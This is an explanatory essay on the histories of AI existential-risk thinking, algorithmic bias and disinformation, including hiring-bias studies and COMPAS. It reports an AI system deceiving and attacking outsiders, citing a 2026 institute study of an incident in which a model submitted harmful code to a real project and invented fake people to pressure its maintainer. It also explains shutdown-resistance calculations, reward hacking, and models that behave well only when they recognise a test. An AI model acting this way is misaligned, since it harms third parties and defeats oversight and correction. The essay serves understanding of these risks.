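# Existential Risk, Algorithmic Bias, and Disinformation and Hate Speech: Three Early Strands of Concern about AI

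## Three concerns and the people who held them

Before "AI safety" became a common phrase, people had at least three separate concerns about artificial intelligence (AI). Some feared that a very capable AI system would pursue goals at odds with human survival, a danger now called existential risk. Others objected to algorithmic bias, in which automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. A third group worked on the problem of machines writing or spreading disinformation and hate speech. The three groups mostly went to different meetings, used different methods and asked for different kinds of proof.

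### One hiring system, three questions

An employer might use a language model to help with hiring. A language model is an AI system trained on a large body of text to predict and produce more text, and ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. The employer would give the model a job advertisement and a résumé, and the model would output yes or no on whether to interview the applicant by telephone, then write the applicant a letter.

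A fairness researcher wants to know whether job applicants from some groups get a yes more often than others for no good reason. The usual test is to submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on fourteen language models, using 24,024 pairs for each, with one distinctively White name and one distinctively Black name in every pair. They subtracted the percentage of Black-named candidates who got a yes from the percentage of White-named candidates who did. For the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment had found at 108 large American firms. But every model from 2024 or later showed either no reliable gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The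 results for gender were similar, with the 2023 model favouring men and most later models favouring women.

A hiring model produces more than a yes or no, so the old bias may persist in its other outputs even if its decisions no longer show it or now lean the other way. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short written assessment. Each model did this twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten cases, by between 1 and 2.8 per cent, while the assessments of the female versions used warmer language.

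Part of that result comes from the design. Besides different names and pronouns, the male versions had added words such as "decisive" and the female versions had words such as "empathetic", and the warmth in the assessments largely followed those added words. Keita and colleagues also tested a smaller set of 300 résumés with identical wording for both sexes. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when they were given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they were given the role of a senior expert. So the size of the bias, and even its direction, can depend on the model, the role and the output that a researcher checks. For example, a screening system could call women back slightly more often and still estimate lower salaries for them.

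Someone whose job is fighting online abuse would look at the letters instead. They would ask whether an applicant could hide an instruction in a résumé that makes the model reply with racial slurs, and whether a fraudster could use the same model to send ten thousand convincing offers of fake jobs. Both might be possible even if the screening is perfectly fair.

A researcher who worries about existential risk would start with the goal the employer gives the system, which might be to raise the share of new staff who are still there after two years. A present-day model might at worst favor applicants with few other options. A far more capable successor, able to plan over years and act on its plans, could also raise the number by spoiling employees' chances elsewhere, falsifying the records, or stopping managers from changing the target. This is a thought experiment about a future machine. The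 callback gap and the abusive letter have little bearing on it, and a fair and polite hiring system could have the same flaw.

### What the terms mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). It is a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). A world war from which humanity recovers is not an existential risk, however terrible, but a permanent stunting of civilisation is, even if nobody dies.

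In the AI version of existential risk, the system itself does the harm, and the victims are everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later. People disagree about when this might happen. The mathematician Olle Häggström observed that the forecast time to the critical breakthrough had shrunk from decades to, quite often, less than ten years. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, therefore wanted to drop the label "long-term" for this concern.

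The classic worry about existential risk from AI is a machine that is indifferent to people. Descriptions of the risk often use the shorthand "hostile goals", which misleads newcomers into picturing a machine that resents its makers. In Bostrom's example, somebody asks a superintelligence (a system far beyond any human in ability) to solve a mathematical problem. It converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made the point in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in a line that others have repeated ever since. He wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

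The online essay *But why would the AI kill us* answers the objection that an indifferent machine might leave people alone by arguing that a machine with other plans would have a reason to take the energy stored in living things. This answer assumes a great deal about the machine's power. Häggström separates the premise that AI can become capable enough to take over the world from the premise that its goals may leave out human welfare, and indifference supports only the second.

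Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The definition leaves open whose intentions should count when they conflict. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence that grew out of a 2023 government summit, allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training moves the model towards the kind they preferred.

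Algorithmic bias means systematic and unfair differences in how an automated system treats groups of people. It can arise without anyone intending it. A system can learn it from records of past human decisions, or its builders can introduce it through the data they choose and the target they set. It is already harming members of particular groups, in this case job applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The difficult part of the definition is deciding what counts as unfair. Gao and colleagues use equal treatment as their standard, so they count bias towards Black-named candidates as a failure just as much as bias towards White-named ones. Somebody with another standard might interpret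 the same numbers differently.

Most researchers on bias belong to AI ethics, the research field that studies fairness, accountability and present social harms. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also lists transparency, privacy and sustainability among the field's principles, and highlights its attention to the experience of communities that AI affects. The field's main conference is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT (the ACM is an association of computer scientists).

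Disinformation is false content that somebody spreads to deceive. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent. A fraudster who writes a fake job offer is producing disinformation, and a man who believes the offer and forwards it is spreading misinformation. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or a religion. Machine-learning researchers usually speak of toxicity, a broader term for hateful, abusive or threatening text, and they measure it with a classifier, a program that scores each piece of text.

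In the third concern, the harm typically comes from a person who uses AI as a tool, though a language model trained on the internet can also produce abuse that nobody asked for. The victims are the people the abuse targets, the people the lies deceive and, when the lies concern an election, the public at large. Like bias, this harm is already happening. The profession that deals with it, trust and safety, developed inside online platforms, where its members handle abuse, hate speech and manipulation.

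The term "AI safety" has a narrow meaning, work on severe harm from advanced AI (chiefly loss of human control and catastrophic misuse), and a broad one, work on any harm from AI, including bias and harmful content. One document can use both. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' report defines a safe system broadly, as one unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. Yet the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition had included. People disagree about who may use the term, and a reader who finds it unexplained should check which sense the writer means.

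### Other ways of counting

The threefold division is a simplification. Some people work on more than one of these problems, and those who have tried to classify the camps disagree on how many there are.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, teaches a course on trust and safety at Stanford University. In *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) lists four communities. Alignment deals with existential risk and with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks. Fairness deals with bias and accountability, and trust and safety deals with platform abuse and its moderation. The fourth, AI security, deals with attacks on the AI systems themselves. The applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé would interest AI security specialists, who would ask how the trick got through, as much as trust and safety specialists, who would ask what the model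 wrote and to whom.

Most academic studies, such as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), count only two communities, AI ethics and AI safety. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the same two "for the sake of convenience" and notes that alignment is sometimes treated as a third. Outsiders may not distinguish even these two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on AI safety, said in a November 2022 talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous.

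People who divide concerns about AI into two strands usually put disinformation under ethics, as Häggström does with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people) and the threat they pose to democracy. This makes sense because bias and disinformation are both harms of present-day systems, but the harms come about differently. An employer can discriminate through a hiring model without meaning to, and the remedy is to find and correct the flaw. The people behind a disinformation campaign intend the harm and will try something else when their first attempt fails. Those who learned to deal with such opponents mostly did so at online platforms, separately from the conferences on fairness. This is enough reason to treat the three strands as distinct, though the groups of people were not completely separate.

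### A short outline, 1965 to 2022

- 1965: The British mathematician I. J. Good argues that a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design a better one still. He calls the result an "intelligence explosion".
- 1996: Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of bias in computer systems: existing social prejudice, technical design, and the way people come to use a system.
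- 2002: Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk, with "badly programmed superintelligence" among the possible causes.
- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter appears in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* carries the argument about machine goals to a wide public.
- 2016: All three concerns have a notable year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turns philosophical worries about AI into a technical research agenda of five problems, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts. The news organisation ProPublica reports that COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly flags Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay within a day, after users get it to post racist abuse.
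- 2018: FAccT (under an earlier name) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society hold their first meetings.
- 2019: OpenAI at first holds back the full version of its language model GPT-2, for fear that people will use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a language model for conversation that the company has trained with RLHF.

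## Existential risk: machines that pursue the wrong goals

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, predicted an intelligence explosion. He wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make it docile. Most later work on existential risk from AI has been about finding a way to do this, or explaining why it is so hard.

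### From Good to Bostrom

For thirty-five years this was mostly a subject for essayists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's idea in 1993 and listed human extinction among the possible results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected much the same machines to arrive in 2045, but thought people would be able to control them. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls the work of this period extremely speculative and has some sympathy with the astronomer Martin Rees, who placed Vinge and Kurzweil on or beyond the "visionary fringe".

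Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI, which he then believed he could make "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards humanity. He still had to decide whose idea of benevolence the machine should follow, and proposed that it do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes then agreed. Burden points out that Yudkowsky left unclear how much agreement would be enough. Over the following years the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012.

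In 2003 Nick Bostrom described a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. Two years later he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk at Oxford until it closed in 2024. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, collected a decade of arguments. One came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who explained in 2008 why machines with quite different goals might behave in similar and dangerous ways.

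### The argument

The case starts from the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny in this sense, since being good at planning does not determine what one plans for. He wanted to rebut the common reassurance that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offered a version of this reassurance in 2024, when she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

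The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a better objection in 2022. The prediction that machines will outgrow human control relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, and people can reflect on their goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis relies on a narrower kind, skill at planning. The argument needs both premises, so "intelligence" must mean the same thing in each. A defender can answer that enough planning skill would do the damage by itself. That seems right, but the defender then has to show that a machine can outgrow human control through planning skill alone.

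Orthogonality establishes only that a bad goal is possible. The argument that one is likely also relies on the claim that people are poor at specifying what they want. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) uses the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. Adding conditions to the wish may not help. Suppose the paperclip machine is told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be certain of its count, so it has a reason to count again, and in the extreme case to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Developers of language models do not write out a goal in this way, but they face a similar difficulty with RLHF, because a model can learn to do whatever earned good ratings, which may differ from what the raters wanted.

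Omohundro noticed that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine that no longer exists cannot make paperclips, cure cancer or win at chess, so a machine with any of these goals has a reason to keep existing. It also has reasons to acquire resources, improve its own abilities and prevent anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It explains why people who hold this view worry so little about which wrong goal a machine might have.

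If that is correct, a capable system will resist correction. Its owners will discover the mistake in its goal only after they have put it to work, and by then the system will have a reason to stop them from fixing it. The last step in the argument is that the system succeeds, which relies on Good's intelligence explosion. A system that improves itself could quickly pass human ability, and would then foresee and counter whatever people tried. This step is the least secure because thought experiments about paperclips do not show how fast a machine could improve, or how much intelligence alone can achieve against people who are alert to the danger. Those are empirical questions.

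### The arithmetic of a switch

A small calculation shows how a system could resist being switched off without fearing death or disliking people. Suppose the system scores 100 points if it finishes a task and nothing if somebody switches it off first, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. If it first disables the switch, it loses 1 point but is sure to finish, so it scores 99. A system that picks the option with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch.

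More generally, the system expects a higher score from disabling the switch whenever the chance of a shutdown times the value of the task exceeds the points it would lose by disabling it. With these figures, a 2% chance of interruption would be enough. One possible defence is to increase that loss. If tampering lost the system 15 points, because guards protect the switch or because the system would probably get caught, the system would leave the switch alone. But a more capable system can probably find a way to tamper that loses fewer points.

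The obvious repair is to award the system points for being off. Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied this repair, and found a problem with each setting:

- If a shutdown pays 50, leaving the switch alone is worth 90 + 5 = 95, which is still less than 99. The system disables it.
- If a shutdown pays 120, the system leaves the switch alone, but it would do better still by behaving so badly that somebody presses it at once.
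- If a shutdown pays 100, the same as the finished task, the system has no reason to touch the switch or to provoke anyone. Now offer it a gamble with an even chance of 150 points or 20. Normally the gamble is worth 85 and the system should decline. But if the bet goes badly it can force a shutdown and collect 100 instead of 20, which raises the value of the gamble to 125. It has become reckless.

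Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues found a more promising approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which is to make the system unsure of what people want. Suppose it believes that its operator would press the switch only if finishing the task would do harm worth minus 50. Disabling the switch then yields 90 − 5 − 1 = 84, less than the 90 it gets by leaving the switch alone, because the operator's decision to press it is useful evidence that finishing would do harm. This works as long as the system remains uncertain and trusts the operator's judgment. Once it is confident that it knows better, the original calculation applies again.

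All of these calculations assume a machine that maximises a score. Burden observes that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously work that way, and that nobody knows whether a very capable AI would have to. So the switch example proves that a score-maximising machine would resist correction, but leaves open whether developers will build one.

### Five problems for machine learning

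Few machine-learning researchers took an interest in these arguments until about 2014. To change that, the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded that year by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It invited academics, industry researchers and the people who had made the risk arguments. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the institute $10 million, most of which went on research grants. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, to build advanced AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, the founders responded to the danger by trying to build such a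 machine themselves.

The paper that made the subject respectable among engineers appeared in June 2016. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote it with five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) hardly mentions superintelligence, except to argue that extreme scenarios are unnecessary for a useful discussion and tend to make it vague. Its subject is accidents, cases in which a designer had one task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. The authors illustrated five kinds of problem with a household cleaning robot:

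- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- Reward hacking: its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner cannot check every decision, yet it has to learn that sweet wrappers go in the bin and lost telephones do not.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping techniques, but it must never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
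- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

Researchers could test all five problems on the systems they already had. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats them as cases of a single instruction, "Do What I Mean", which is also what Midas needed. A robot that blinds itself to satisfy the goal its makers gave it has the same fault as the paperclip machine, but it does little damage and a student can study it in an afternoon.

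The translation left some things out. None of the five problems involves a system that fights its owners for control, so solving all five would not settle Bostrom's question. The definition of an accident also depends on what the designer intended, so it excludes harm to other people from a system that works as intended. An employer, for example, may be satisfied with screening software that turns away good candidates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each that the original framework did not adequately address. Amodei and his colleagues had mentioned fairness and privacy as worthwhile work of a different kind, which helped to establish the idea that safety and fairness are separate subjects. Later lists were broader. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks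 and colleagues added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system, including its effect on cyberattacks.

### Why start early

People who hold this view differ a great deal about the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the title is literally true of superhuman AI. Many others think disaster is fairly unlikely but that preventing it still deserves more work than almost anything else. Their best argument is that the disaster could be irreversible. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes, and regulators learned from drugs that had hurt people. Learning this way requires people to survive the failure and remain in control. If a superintelligent system with the wrong goal cannot be corrected, humanity probably gets only one attempt to build such a system safely.

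The case for working on existential risk from AI is stronger because few people do. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only about 400 people in the world worked directly on reducing it, so one more researcher or grant could make a noticeable difference. There is also a case for starting early, because nobody can say how long a solution will take or how soon it will be needed. The shutdown problem is easy to state but has no generally accepted solution after a decade. If the research takes fifteen years and the machines arrive in ten, waiting for clear evidence of danger means starting too late.

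Even counting only people now alive, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion is 80 million deaths in expectation. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, implies a much larger expected loss, but the argument does not depend on it.

In 2023, four researchers at Google and Canadian universities, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God the safe choice however unlikely God may be. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager would justify anything. The comparison is fair against someone who would act on any probability. It has less force against someone who puts the risk at 1%, because people buy insurance against smaller risks than that. But the 1% is a judgment about an event without precedent, not a measurement,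 and most of the disagreement is about that number. The claim that the problem is neglected is also weaker now, because by 2026 the leading AI companies had staff working on alignment and governments ran institutes to test their models.

### Money, forums and a shared culture

Philanthropy paid for much of the field's growth. After Musk's grant the largest source was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy came to AI through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. 80,000 Hours advised talented graduates to go into the field. Most of the field's discussion took place online. Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009, and the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum followed.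 An argument could circulate on these forums for years before anyone submitted it to a journal.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors examined four places where members of the AI safety community form and spread their beliefs: forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. The forums and career advisers that drew newcomers in also taught them which questions mattered, and some of them went on to jobs in companies, universities and government. Moral conviction and factual claims had become hard to separate, and Ahmed and co-authors thought outsiders needed to understand this before judging the claims.

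This is a good reason for caution about, say, a survey of the community's own forecasts, because people who read, fund and hire one another can mistake agreement for evidence. It does not make the community's arguments wrong, and other small fields with a mission would probably look similar if examined the same way. The strand's critics can be careless too. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber about the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 describes fairly accurately how AI safety went from a hobby of a few small communities to a rich and influential cause. But it also describes the summit as looking "hundreds of years" ahead, when many of the people most worried about extinction were by then talking about a decade or two.

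### Would people stop it in time?

Many critics accept that a superintelligence could have bad goals and deny that it could get far with them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was himself warning of existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.)

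Richards and colleagues argue that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment, and that AI can do none of these on its own. AI does not compete with people for resources because it depends on them for electricity, chips, and repairs. A superintelligence would recognize this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that make their oxygen. That would change only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, but robots were improving far more slowly than software. AI could kill on a huge scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be a terrible idea even with an unintelligent machine. Each of these developments would take years and happen in plain view, so people could stop at each one.

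In reply, Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after. They have little confidence in the later ones. A system that surpasses people at nearly everything could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to work for it, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more confidence in the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and then all refrain from building it. New abilities have often surprised the developers of large models, and no laboratory paused when an open letter in 2023 asked them to do so for six months.

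An employee of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, co-wrote this reply, and a vice-president at Google Research co-wrote the objection. Neither affiliation shows which side is right. The reply depends mostly on the definition of superintelligence. If a system can by definition outwit everyone, the later checkpoints will of course fail. Richards and colleagues have a stronger case for systems that are dangerous but beatable, which probably have to come first and would give people warning and practice. But they assume that people will use the opportunity. A system's dependence on humans is also a weaker protection than they suggest, because it can need human labour without humans being in charge.

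### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In November 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no step in the argument for existential risk had yet been observed. He found no sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment, and he thought language models' tendency to flatter their users was closer to excessive deference than to the cold pursuit of a goal.

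Eight months later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an accident while using a hacking exercise on a simulated network to measure the skills of seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, ten of which included actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs, by Anthropic's count. In the worst case, the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

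Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. According to the institute, the deception was a by-product of the model trying to complete its task. The conditions were unusual, though. Staff had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and they had not told the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed.

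One possible excuse for the attack was that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, as it often wrote in its reasoning. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) introduced a longer study of this question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to insert as many as sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they sampled, even with all sixteen. When they separately asked it whether the attack would harm a real person, it usually said yes. An explicit order not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

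The bad reasons in the model's answers all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack was therefore acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours conclusions that let the models continue, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

This supports the middle of the argument, because an ordinary assigned task led a system to a harmful sub-goal that nobody had given it, and information that should have stopped it mostly did not. El Louadi's picture of an over-deferential machine does not fit that behaviour well. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its surroundings were fake. Four other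 models did it in between 0.3% and 8% of runs, and two never did. Such behaviour seems to be rare outside tests of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of some 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training, that found four cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems, all during hacking exercises, and nothing else as serious.

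There is much less evidence for the rest of the argument. The agents in the UK AISI test pursued a goal that people had set, and that goal lasted only as long as the exercise. No agent tried to break out of its enclosure or attack the institute's own systems, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the alarm. So the test did not produce the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted, though it was not designed to look for it. It also provides no evidence on whether a machine can improve itself without limit or defeat organised human resistance. A 60% rate of attempted attacks on software projects cannot be converted into even a rough probability of extinction.

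It is more informative about checkpoints. Two of them worked, a suspicious reviewer and a security alarm, although the alarm came up to three days after the behaviour began and the institute called the margin narrow in several cases. The checkpoint before release is harder to judge. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked in the simulated scenarios, but they were also much more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better alignment or this awareness of testing explained the better score, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would still pass.

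## Algorithmic bias: unequal treatment by automated systems

An automated system can also cause harm by working as its author intended. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to copy the way his colleagues chose applicants for interview. It copied them well, including their practice of marking down women and people with foreign-sounding names.

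### An admissions program in London

Franglen hoped to save work and make the selection more consistent. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90 to 95% with theirs. From 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the surname and place of birth. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

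Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The school accepted that the allegations were true and revised its procedures, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988). The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

The program introduced no new prejudice, and St George's was not unusually discriminatory. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Staff at other schools may well have discriminated more, but their rules were unwritten, so no commission could inspect them. Writing the rules into a program made St George's apply them to every applicant, and also made it possible to prove they existed. Yet nobody checked for years, because many of the staff did not know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias.

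In 1996 the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published the first widely used classification of bias in computer systems. St George's is a case of what they called pre-existing bias, which comes from people and institutions and enters a system through its designers or its data. Technical bias comes from the limits of the design. An airline booking system, for example, has to list flights in some order, and if travel agents mostly book from the first screen, the order favours some airlines. Emergent bias appears only in use, as when people apply a program to a population its designers did not have in mind. The type of bias affects which remedies work, since better programming would not have helped the applicants to St George's, and testing before release may not find emergent bias.

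### From adverts to a conference

Philosophers and social scientists had written about the politics of technology well before 1996, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats algorithmic bias as a full academic subject from the late 1990s. But the field lacked measurements of large commercial systems. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, made one after she searched for her own name and saw an advert headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her.

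In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) took 63 first names given mostly to Black or mostly to White babies and searched two websites for 2,184 full names of real people who had them. On the site that carried more of the adverts studied, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely than a White-identifying one to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest. On one site, searches for DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced such adverts 81 to 86% of the time, compared with 23 to 29% for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. But Dustin, a mostly White name, also produced them 81% of the time on one site and 100% on the other, so the overall difference is a better guide than the most striking names.

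Nobody established the cause. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* notes that both companies denied racial profiling, and that Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, whatever the first name. Both could have been telling the truth if this was emergent bias, with the prejudice coming from users. An advertising system that learns which wording attracts clicks will show "Arrested?" more often beside Black names if the public clicks on it more often there.

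The first regular series of meetings on such problems began on 12 December 2014 with a one-day workshop in Montreal, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised at a large machine-learning conference. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a White House report from that year, which had warned that data systems could discriminate even when their makers did not intend it. The organisers asked machine-learning researchers how to remove bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, and which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful.

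The mathematician Cathy O'Neil described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). One team had created fake Google users who differed only in gender, and found that the male users saw many more adverts connected with jobs paying over $200,000. Another proposed ranking men and women separately and taking the best of each, which O'Neil recognised as a mathematical form of affirmative action. Lawyers and people who worked with civil rights groups also attended. In a discussion of how to persuade politicians, the participants decided that they needed "cherry-picked examples of our own", because people respond to stories about innocent victims. They were probably right about politicians, but a case that campaigners choose for its effect may not be typical, which is a reason to look closely at the numbers behind the field's famous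 cases.

The workshop grew into the conference now called FAccT, which first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school. The organisers' announcement, ACM FAccT (2018), lists 17 peer-reviewed papers, more than 450 expected attendees and two main speakers, Sweeney and the law professor Deborah Hellman. Google and Facebook Research were among the funders, although the field studied both companies' products. The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and took its present name after the 2020 meeting. By 2025 it was accepting about 200 papers a year.

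### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous of those cases is COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. ProPublica obtained the scores of people jailed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records to find out whether the police had arrested them again within two years. COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) gives the results for 7,214 defendants, from which these percentages come:

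| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high score. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. Northpointe relied on the last row. It argued that the scores were fair because a judge who saw a high score could draw roughly the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race. The criminologist Anthony Flores and two colleagues made the related point that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and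 White defendants with the same score were about equally likely to return to custody.

Apart from a mistake ProPublica made in building its dataset, both sides had their figures right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake matters for the last row of the table but has little effect on the two middle rows, so the main finding still holds.

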